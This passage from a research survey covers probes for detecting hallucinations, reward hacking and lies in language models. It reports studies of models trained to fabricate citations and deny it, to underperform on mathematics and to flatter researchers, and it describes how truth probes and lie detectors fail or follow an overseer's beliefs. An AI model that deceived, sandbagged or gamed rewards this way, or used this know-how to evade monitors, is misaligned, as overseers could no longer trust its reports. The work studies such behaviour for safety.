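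For ELK, the main problem is that the grader had information that the model lacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro could search the web, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma had only what it learned in training. When the original model tried to correct an unsupported detail, it succeeded 15% of the time and failed to address the error 73% of the time. Most of these hallucinations therefore probably came from missing knowledge rather than from knowledge the model failed to report. Gemini also graded the final results with the same prompts, so a probe that had learned Gemini's mistakes would have been scored as accurate. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, but hand-checking works only where a person can find the answer.

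### From invented facts to cheating

Five of the paper's seven authors later helped to build probes for misconduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) is about reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a bug or stealing an answer key. The researchers tested three capable open models on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. They seem to use the term broadly, since their typical cases include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorised solution.

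Researchers found a direction in the models' activations by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples. To see what it represented, they looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another describes a system for converting aerial photographs into maps, which cheated by hiding information in an almost invisible signal. Neither passage is a coding task, which suggests the direction represents something more general than a quirk of the code examples.

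Goodfire reports that probes for this signal generalize well beyond their training data and catch cheating missed by other monitors that read the model's written reasoning. Such cases are closer to ELK than an invented citation is, because the model may have represented its own conduct as cheating while the overseer, who saw only the text, didn't know. But a case can be counted as a success only if someone eventually establishes that the model cheated, so the result doesn't show how well the probes would detect cheating that nobody can recognise even afterwards.

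The synthetic examples also let researchers avoid grading real behaviour, because they already know which examples they wrote to show cheating. This approach again depends on easy-to-hard generalization, from obvious cheating to subtle cheating.

### The direction of borrowing

Much of the borrowing between safety research and hallucination research went from safety to hallucination work, as the papers' own credits show. Prasad and colleagues say that their attention probes follow McKenzie and colleagues (2025) and Kramár and colleagues (2026), whose work they cite for monitoring model behaviour. Obeso and colleagues took the penalty they apply to the highest score in each detail from two 2025 papers, one on classifiers that defend against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and one on monitoring activations.

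Hallucination research supplied other parts. The idea of labelling individual details came from *HalluEntity*, a dataset that marks which names and facts in a text are invented. LongFact came from research on factual accuracy. Orgad and colleagues found that the signal is concentrated at particular tokens, which helped to justify using the highest score.

Alignment funders also paid for some of the hallucination research. Obeso and colleagues thank a training programme for alignment researchers, the Long-Term Future Fund and a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They also received a $6,000 grant from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind through Manifund, a funding platform that gives AI safety experts their own budgets to distribute (*Manifund 2025 Regrants*).

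On the project's funding page, Manifund's *Hallucination Detector*, Nanda described long answers as a good task for improving monitoring methods and hoped for insights that would carry over to higher-stakes problems such as deception. Nanda was also supervising the project and became a co-author, so this isn't an independent assessment, but it shows that at least one funder deliberately chose hallucinations as practice for alignment. Goodfire similarly describes hallucinations as a testbed for other tasks where checking the output is expensive or impossible.

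Alignment researchers would probably have built most of the probes without hallucination research. The first truth probes came from AI safety, and safety researchers were already using attention probes before Prasad and colleagues adopted them. Other groups are working on similar tools without studying hallucinations. For example, King's College London's *Project to verify AI models with confidence awarded major grant* describes plans for probes that detect early signs of misaligned behaviour, with rigorous estimates of how reliable the probes are.

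It is less clear that alignment researchers would have found such a good setting for developing these tools without hallucination research. Ordinary models produce huge numbers of hallucinations without any special training, and researchers can check many of them with a search engine. Deception is much harder to study at this scale, because researchers usually have to stage it or train a model to do it. Commercial demand for accurate chatbots also gives people outside alignment a reason to pay for the work. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* independently developed probes for long answers that need little compute, and tested detection methods on models of up to 405 billion parameters. I can only estimate from these cases, but hallucination research seems to have sped up the engineering more than it changed what was possible.

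### What still works when nobody can label

Alignment researchers can reuse these tools to very different degrees in the knowledge gap:

| Tool | Use in the knowledge gap |
|---|---|
| Attention probes and penalties for whole details | Usable, with training labels from elsewhere |
| Monitoring while the model writes | Still cheap, but with an unknown error rate |
| Calibration | Can be set on checkable questions, but not verified beyond them |
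| Rewards from a frozen copy | Usable, but training may exploit the probe's mistakes |
| Labels from web search | Not available |

Probe designs carry over to alignment work better than the other tools. An attention probe works the same way whether its labels come from a search engine, easy questions or examples written by researchers. It can find a signal spread across a long passage, which would be useful for an ELK reporter that has to read a whole program or plan. But a better design doesn't determine which of several signals the probe finds, since correctness labels can fit both truth and the overseer's belief.

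Alignment work can also reuse probes as low-compute monitors. A probe can run even on text that no person could check, and an imperfect one could still pick out a few cases for closer study. Prasad and colleagues suggest sending cases to a more resource-intensive checker when the probe's output is uncertain. In the knowledge gap, though, that checker may also be unable to determine the answer, and a probe that follows human opinion could give wrong answers with high confidence.

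A probe is calibrated when its scores match real frequencies, so about 90 of every 100 details it scores near 0.9 should be false. Prasad and colleagues checked this for their probes, and the same check would help anyone deciding how much to trust a score. But it requires counting how many of the details were actually false. An overseer can do that for court cases and citations, but not for security holes that no human would find, and can only hope that 0.9 means the same thing there. Statistical guarantees have a similar limit because they generally assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones.

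Reusing a probe as a reward is riskier than reusing it as a monitor. If the probe tracks what the overseer believes, a monitor will miss falsehoods that the overseer believes, but a reward will also train the model to produce them. Reinforcement learning tries many outputs and reinforces those that score well, much as the SmartVault's search may find actions that only make the diamond look safe. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model doesn't prevent this, because the model being trained can exploit the probe's mistakes through its text alone.

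Neither the web-search labels nor the evidence of accuracy that rests on them carries over to the knowledge gap. Applying the same labelling rule there could even do harm. Counting undecided details as hallucinated is reasonable for a suspiciously precise date, but the rule would also mislabel a true discovery that nobody had published. The probe would then learn to reject the kind of knowledge that ELK is meant to recover. Prasad and colleagues used a stronger model as the grader, but that can't help with the most capable model, because no better-informed model exists to grade it.

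## Tests in which the model knows more than its overseer

Experimenters can study questions that an overseer gets wrong by choosing a weak overseer. For example, a strong model could review code while a much smaller model acts as the overseer. The experimenters could keep a correct list of the security holes, hidden from the overseer and used only to score the result.

Mallen and colleagues describe an earlier version of this set-up, called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than the experts who evaluate the outcome. The experts have to be better than the model because nobody could measure progress on questions that the experts couldn't answer either.

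Ordinary hallucination benchmarks have no weak overseer. The training and test labels come from the same answer key, which on trivia usually contains facts the model doesn't know. Researchers could create a knowledge gap by hiding part of the key and having a weaker model label those questions instead, but they would also need evidence that the stronger model knows the answers.

### Showing that the model knows

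Finke and colleagues propose three properties for a model organism (a model deliberately trained to show a behaviour) that withholds what it knows. The first, selectivity, means that the model withholds answers only where the overseer would also fail, since otherwise the overseer would notice. The second, robustness, means that it keeps withholding answers when people try to get them out of it. If simple methods work on it, their success is little evidence of how they would do on more capable models. The third, retention, means that the model still has the knowledge it withholds. Without retention, a failed attempt to elicit the knowledge would be uninformative.

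In a test of finding flaws in short programs, a strong model found about 71% of the flaws in hard items, and its overseer, a smaller model, found about 8%. At least 63% of the flaws in hard items were therefore found only by the strong model. On easy items, the strong model found 98% and the overseer 91%, so the overseer could also label plenty of questions.

A high probe score isn't enough to show that a model knows more than its output reveals. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered "YES" every time, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for types of argument not in the probe's training data.

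Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was visible in the output probabilities. The model always preferred "YES" to "NO", but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. The margin alone had an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the threshold for a "YES" raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% without a probe. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 0.99 and the margin 0.98, so the probe added almost nothing.

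Villuri and colleagues also tested models that wrote their own answers, which is the more usual set-up. On new data, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. This is a serious problem for claims about hidden knowledge, though the result may depend on the task. Gekhman and colleagues' probes ranked factual answers better than the models' output probabilities did. Experimenters need to compare what a probe detects with what an overseer could learn from the output.

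### Probing without labels

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to avoid the overseer's mistakes with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a probe that uses no labels. They write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and save the model's activations for both texts.

The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the last word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability $p^+$ of being true and the "No" text a probability $p^-$. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

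$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \left[\min(p^+, p^-)\right]^2$$

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could satisfy this by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the lower probability towards zero.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
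|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss doesn't determine which answer is true, because a probe with $p^+ = 0$ and $p^- = 1$ also scores zero. In their tests, Burns and colleagues took whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so they did use the labels for this one choice.

On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate (82.1% before and 83.8% after). The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this result is essentially about one model. The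 datasets also used questions that people can answer, such as whether a film review is positive.

### The most prominent feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out knowledge. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, and let $h$ be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the others. A probe that sets $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a loss of

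$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \left[\min(h, 1-h)\right]^2 = 0$$

So a probe that detects whether the question contains the word "banana" can be as consistent and confident as one that detects the truth.

The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that such a probe could be linear. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on film reviews with the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of them perfectly separated the prompts by which word had been added.

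A more realistic test added the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. CCS and two other label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. The prompt encouraged this by describing Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. The probe may also have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end.

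Another experiment left the opinion unstated. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the accurate ones only in their random starting weights.

This is evidence that the worry about human simulators also applies to probes trained without labels. It fits Herrmann and Levinstein's objection that people's beliefs follow the rule for negation too. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated consistency checks to have the same weakness.

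A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. This is unsurprising, because Alice's opinion was random and the labels included many cases where it was wrong. Such labels may not exist for questions beyond human ability, and the researchers leave open whether supervised or label-free methods face the harder problem.

### Quirky models

Mallen and colleagues' "quirky" models, which answer correctly for "Alice" but not for "Bob", made it possible to compare the two approaches. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 37 + 15 = 62. Mallen and colleagues made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on 12 tasks.

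The experimenters simulated a knowledge gap by restricting the probes' training data. For each task, they treated the easiest quarter of the questions as ones an overseer could check and the hardest quarter as ones it couldn't. For addition problems, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number. The probes learned only from easy questions with Alice in the prompt, and the main test used hard questions with Bob in the prompt. The experimenters had the correct answers to all the questions.

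Their measure of success was the share of the gap in AUROC that a probe recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor comes from a probe trained to give Bob's answers and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts. On hard questions the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79 and so recovered about 75% of the gap, compared with 89% when the training and test questions were equally hard. The result varied by task, from 40% on science questions to 92% on whether a city is in the northern hemisphere. (On two other tasks the floor and ceiling were too close together for the share to mean much.)

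The best probe used labels. CCS, which doesn't use them, recovered 54% when trained on the same easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including the hard ones from Bob's prompts. Label-free methods are attractive mainly because they can learn from questions nobody can label, but here that made CCS worse. Its one advantage was that it rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers, whereas supervised probes sometimes did in the later layers.

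Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers. They recorded the normal pattern of probe scores across the layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores on new questions departed from it. This measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. An overseer could use this method to reject an answer without knowing the correct one.

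*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) repeated the experiment on Mamba, which has a different architecture that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions again worked on Bob's hard ones, with AUROCs above 0.7. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one architecture, although both experiments used the same tasks and much of the same code.

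These are the most encouraging results for supervised probes, but the set-up favours them. Fine-tuning taught each model a single task, with correct answers whenever Alice appeared. This may have made the correct answer unusually easy for a probe to find. Bob's errors also follow simple rules, and a probe that predicted a competent person's beliefs would pass the same tests.

Mallen and colleagues point out a further limitation. Their probes learn from Alice's prompts, where the model uses its knowledge of the truth. Another model might always say what its overseer will accept, which matches the truth on every question the overseer can check. The overseer would then have no equivalent prompts for training a probe.

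### When the harder question needs more steps

Easy-to-hard generalization also depends on what makes a question hard. Mallen and colleagues' hard addition problems have the same form as their easy ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) instead made statements harder by increasing the number of steps needed to check them.

One of the easier statements is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A harder version lists five cities. A probe trained on the lists of two had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the lists of five, while a probe trained on the lists of five reached 0.82. Llama-3.1-8B therefore represented useful information about the harder statements that the probe trained on the easier ones missed.

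The results for arithmetic were similar. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. Here the model may not have worked out the answer, since in one version even a probe trained on three-operation sums scored only 0.59. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers. They also note that harder statements were longer, so length may explain part of the drop, and that they tested no model above 9 billion parameters.

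This is a problem for an ELK reporter that learns from simple facts. Checking whether a complicated program is safe takes many steps, but the overseer would have correct labels only for programs that can be checked in a few.

### Three challenges for elicitation

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests were too easy because true and false examples were equally common, every question had a definite answer, and nothing in the data was more prominent to the model than truth. Its datasets remove each of these conditions. The methods could use unlabelled examples of the hard task and labelled examples of a much easier one, while the experimenters kept the correct answers for scoring.

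The easy examples were statements comparing the sizes of two numbers. Canavan and colleagues tested these main methods:

| Method | Labels used |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting, which shows the model examples that it labelled itself in earlier rounds | None |
| CCS | None |
| Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which paired "Yes" and "No" activations differ most | None |
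| Probe trained on easy data | Number comparisons |
| CCS combined with training on easy data | Number comparisons |
| Ensembles of up to 256 random or PCA probes | None, or number comparisons to weight the probes |
| Probe or prompt given correct answers, as a ceiling | The hard task itself |

The last two approaches in their comparison were combined methods and ensembles. A combined method might find several candidate features in the hard data without labels, then use easy labels to help exclude the wrong ones. An ensemble might help if at least some of its probes track the truth.

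#### Prominent features other than truth

Canavan and colleagues took school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a distraction to one of the two solutions at random. When the prompt stated that a professor favoured one solution's answer, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion is the most relevant distraction for ELK, because a human simulator would follow such an opinion.

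Other datasets contained naturally occurring distractions. Canavan and colleagues asked whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct. Every method except the ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When they asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their sexual explicitness, or better.

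The two exceptions are hard to use in practice. PCA ensembles avoided the distraction in the political data but not in the comments, and bootstrapped prompting did the reverse. Without correct labels, an overseer wouldn't know which method to trust on a new task.

#### Unbalanced examples

An overseer looking for rare misconduct will mostly have examples of good behaviour. This could be a problem for CCS, because its normalisation relies on a mixture of true and false statements. If every claim in the training data is true, "Yes" is always right and "No" is always wrong, so subtracting each answer's average should also remove the difference between true and false.

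The results only partly matched this prediction. On mathematics problems, CCS and PCA probes did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but as well as usual or better when all were wrong. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

They also used sequences of computer commands from AI agents, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons achieved an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with Llama-3.1-70B. This probe never used the hard data, so the balance of that data couldn't affect it. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it scored 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS could reach on balanced data.

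Remarkably, learning which of two numbers is larger helped a probe to detect malware, and this is the paper's best result for easy-to-hard generalization. A possible confound is that a weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a probe could have used signs of that model's style to tell them apart. In their summary of the work on the forum LessWrong, Canavan and colleagues also mention answer length as a distracting feature in this dataset.

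#### Questions without a definite answer

A good reporter should be confident only where the model has knowledge to report. Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted high scores for correct solutions, low scores for incorrect ones, and scores in between for the political claims. They measured this as

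$$R = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Here $G$ is the set of scores on mathematics and $X$ is an equal mixture of the mathematics and political scores. Suppose a method gives 1 to correct solutions, 0 to incorrect ones and 0.5 to every political claim. The variance of $G$ is then 0.25 and that of $X$ is 0.125, so $R$ is 1. If the method instead scores political claims the same way as mathematics, $R$ is 0.5.

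Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics alone. Some probes had learned to separate mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

Hallucination research might help most with this challenge, because its detectors often respond to a model's uncertainty. But the comparison included no hallucination detector, and a question about values differs from a factual question whose answer the model doesn't know.

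#### How much the failures show

No method was reliable across the three challenges, and combining methods or using ensembles helped only in some cases. The label-free methods also had help that a real overseer would lack. For example, Canavan and colleagues used correct answers to decide which end of a label-free probe's scale meant "true".

The study by Canavan and colleagues doesn't show that supervised probes in general would fail. The easy-data probe was trained only on number comparisons, which are a very narrow sample of true and false statements. Adding other simple factual datasets made little difference in preliminary tests on the mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues needed dozens of varied datasets to reach about 70% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, and nobody tested a probe like theirs on these challenges. Canavan and colleagues also didn't test methods that fine-tune the whole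 model.

The main worry is that a method could do well on ordinary benchmarks but fail silently on the task it was meant for, and the overseer may not find out until the failure has caused harm.

### The missing test for hallucination probes

A supervised hallucination probe has some advantages over the probes in these experiments. It can learn from thousands of errors in a model's own writing, on many subjects. It may also work without text written by the strong model. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on Mistral-Small-24B's activations as it processed text written by the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and the probe scored within 0.02 AUROC of one trained on Mistral's own text. An overseer could therefore train a probe on a strong model by labeling a weak model's simpler claims.

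But the evidence on unfamiliar questions gives little reason for confidence. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors failed to carry over even between similar question-answering tasks, and that elaborate detectors had no clear advantage over linear probes. This and Poulis and colleagues' results suggest that a hallucination probe would probably lose much of its accuracy on questions well beyond its training data. It might still be useful on hard questions that resemble the easy ones it was trained on, as Mallen and colleagues' probes were.

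Lower accuracy would be less dangerous than following the overseer's mistakes, and the existing experiments say little about whether a hallucination probe would do that. No published study appears to have tested it directly. The test would need these steps:

1. Collect yes-or-no claims that a strong model judges correctly and a weak overseer judges wrongly, with about as many true claims as false ones. The experimenters need reliable answers from another source.
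2. Train a hallucination probe on the strong model's activations, using only labels that the weak overseer could produce. Keep the overseer's mistakes in the training data.
3. Fix the probe before the test, then score it against both the truth and the overseer's verdicts.
4. Compare it with a detector that uses only the text and with a probe on the overseer's own activations.

Using the same probe across prompts matters because retraining it can change what it measures. When Jayabahu retrained a probe for each of 14 prompts, the probes' AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from far below chance to perfect. A single probe trained on another prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials.

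On claims that the overseer always gets wrong, the two AUROCs add up to 1, as in Jayabahu's game. A high AUROC for truth would be good evidence that the probe had learned more than the overseer's opinions, and a very low one would be good evidence of a human simulator. A result near 0.5 would suggest that the probe had stopped working.

Code review would be a natural place to start, because the gap that Finke and colleagues measured leaves many flaws that only the strong model finds. To establish what the strong model knows, the experimenters could ask it openly, and then check whether the probe agrees. In a real case of ELK, the overseer couldn't rely on the model's answers, because the model might be concealing what it believes.

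## Tests in which the model says what it does not believe

A model that conceals what it believes will sometimes have to make statements it believes are false. To test whether a truth probe works on such statements, researchers need examples of them. Collecting false statements isn't enough, because they can have several causes.

Take a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. A language model might produce one for at least four reasons:

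| Why the model writes the citation | Does it believe the paper exists? | Is it lying? |
|---|---|---|
| It half-remembers the topic and fills in plausible details | Yes, or it has no settled belief | No |
| It makes up a source so that its answer looks more convincing | No | Yes |
| Training has made it add references of this kind by reflex | Possibly no belief either way | Hard to tell |
| It is writing lines for a dishonest professor in a story | No | Not in the usual sense |

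A correctness label marks all four citations as wrong, because a web search won't find the paper. This is fine for a hallucination detector, since a reader could mistake any of them for a real source. An ELK reporter has to distinguish lying from guessing. It should reveal that the paper doesn't exist if the model is lying, but it may only be able to report the model's doubt if the model is guessing.

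### Error, lying and playing a role

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false when making it. By this standard, sincere mistakes and vague answers aren't lies, but a true statement can be. For example, a model has lied if it tries to make up a citation and happens to name a real paper, even though the citation would be labelled correct.

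This definition doesn't require any intention to deceive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on detecting the narrower category of strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty, and therefore can't show that a detector works.

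Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead probably isn't thinking about what the predator will believe, whereas a poker player who bluffs is thinking about the opponent's beliefs. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is more like the opossum. A model that fabricates citations could be too. If training only taught it to attach a plausible reference to any answer about AI safety, there may be no belief about the reference for a probe to find. Changing the circumstances might help to settle this. If the reader promises to look up every reference, a model that fabricates in order to persuade should become more careful, whereas one acting on reflex would probably carry on as before.

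Role-play makes labels unreliable in another way. In one honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret agent who guards documents under the White House and has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, and assured the President that everything was secure. The benchmark would label this dishonest. But actors and novelists say or write false things without trying to fool anyone, and Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the situation was real. When they asked Gemini who would most likely write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

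A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If the first prompt did change Gemini's view of itself, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake. So when a model contradicts something it said under another prompt, it may be lying, acting or sincerely mistaken.

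Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and think each would help somewhat. One is to label answers using the reasoning that many models write first. But this would label a lie as honest whenever the written reasoning didn't mention it, so a detector that only picks up talk of deception would get a perfect score. Another is to study AI agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. If a model searched for a paper, found nothing and cited it anyway, that would be much better evidence of lying than the citation alone.

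They claim that nobody can currently check whether deception detectors work in the cases that matter most. They don't predict that the detectors will fail.

### Thirteen models with hidden habits

Cooney and colleagues tried to build better test cases, and they distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a lie detector is one auditing tool among many, and a moderate signal is useful even if it comes from general misbehaviour rather than lying. Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, such as the claim that there is at least a 95% probability that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. Such claims have to hold whether or not the model is honest, which makes the strong hope much closer to ELK.

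The first test covered lies induced by prompts, in 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Each model was asked trivia questions that it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, this time with one of 64 prompts that encourage lying or one of 64 that encourage honesty. The lying prompts used pressure, role-play or direct instructions, and half also told the model to stick to its lie when challenged.

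They then trained models to lie. They trained each of seven hidden behaviours into two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, which produced 13 model organisms after they excluded one that didn't lie consistently enough. Some models fabricated citations in answers about AI safety. Others secretly believed that the user was male or female, underperformed on mathematics questions in English, promoted themselves, flattered researchers from Anthropic, or steered people away from anything that harms animals.

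To create the citation fabricator, Cooney and colleagues prompted the model to reason explicitly that its policy is to make up sources, present them as real, and deny it if asked. They recorded the model's reasoning and answers on about 2,000 questions designed around the behaviour, plus some ordinary trivia, and had GPT-5.5 make small edits. They then trained the model on these transcripts without the prompt.

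Cooney and colleagues asked the model 40 questions about its habit, such as whether it deliberately fabricates citations. The detectors had to judge the model's denials, which were the lies, rather than the fake citations themselves. Control questions asked about habits the model didn't have, so "no" was an honest answer.

As evidence of belief, they kept only answers in which the model's reasoning clearly showed that it knew about its hidden behaviour. For the gender and mathematics models, they also wrote new tasks in which the belief mattered indirectly. In one, a user asks for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", and the model has to choose between a masculine and a feminine adjective. The gender models based on Qwen 3.5 used the intended gender in 60% of these tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. On 94% of new questions, the mathematics models reasoned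 about underperforming. They wrote no such tasks for the citation fabricator, so the only evidence for its belief is reasoning that it had learned to write.

#### Four detectors

Two of the detectors are probes. The Apollo probe, from an earlier study, is trained on the model's activations as it reads sentences under a prompt asking for honesty or deception. For the new Did-You-Lie probe, the model is asked whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activation at its "yes" or "no". The third detector uses 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, which the model is asked after its answer, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The fourth is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation, including the model's reasoning but not any prompt that told the model to lie, and rates the likelihood that the model lied.

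Cooney and colleagues mainly report balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the lies that a detector catches and the honest answers that it correctly leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the medians for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
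|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three got much worse, but balanced accuracy makes the probes look worse than they are. With an AUROC of 0.75, the Apollo probe still scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer three times out of four. The bigger problem was its threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chatbot answers. Few of the trained lies can have scored above it. For example, a detector that catches 5% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52. An overseer with some labelled lies could choose a better threshold, but in a real case of ELK there might be none.

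The medians may also understate how much the Did-You-Lie probe's score fell. In the detailed results, it scored 0.93 and 0.88 on prompted lies by the two original Qwen models.

Fine-tuning doesn't explain the whole drop. Cooney and colleagues also gave the prompts for the gender behaviour to a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still had balanced accuracies of about 0.5, which is chance, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie whether the model is prompted or fine-tuned to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so its drop on the fine-tuned models is more likely to come from the fine-tuning.

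On the trained models, the judge had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.82, but this was below the 0.97 and 0.95 it reached on prompted lies by the original Qwen models. Its lead is partly due to how Cooney and colleagues verified beliefs. They kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge reads the reasoning. On prompted lies by Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers, the judge scored only 0.53.

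All four detectors worked better on prompted lies when the models were more capable, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general capability index. It isn't clear whether this also holds for trained lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach for current methods and that the weak hope remains plausible. They didn't train any model to evade the detectors, and such training can make probes less reliable.

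### Verifying a belief to test a belief detector

To label an answer as a lie, experimenters have to show that the model believes the opposite. Showing this is a form of lie detection, so the test can only include lies that some method already detects. Cooney and colleagues call this circular. They tried to limit the problem by verifying beliefs in the model's reasoning and testing most detectors without access to that reasoning. But they note that beliefs that are easy to find by one method may also be easier to find by others. If so, even the low scores above could overstate how well the detectors work.

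Belief labels exist only where someone can check what the model believes, just as correctness labels exist only where an overseer can check the fact. If a model hid a belief from every available method, testers would either label it honest or leave it out of the test data.

Skipping verification doesn't help. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms from earlier work and found limited evidence that most of them believe what they supposedly lie about. Confessions are weak evidence too. Llama-3.3-70B, without any special training, admitted to fabricating citations on 8 of 40 questions, while each of two ordinary Qwen models did so on 1 of 40. (A confession from Llama may even be true in a loose sense, since ordinary models do make up citations.)

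#### Better probes on the same models

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of the same model organisms. Their training set has about 163,000 conversations in which the text itself shows whether the model's last statement is false. For example, the model may misreport the result of an earlier search. Their main probe is a small transformer that reads many tokens across six layers, instead of a single activation.

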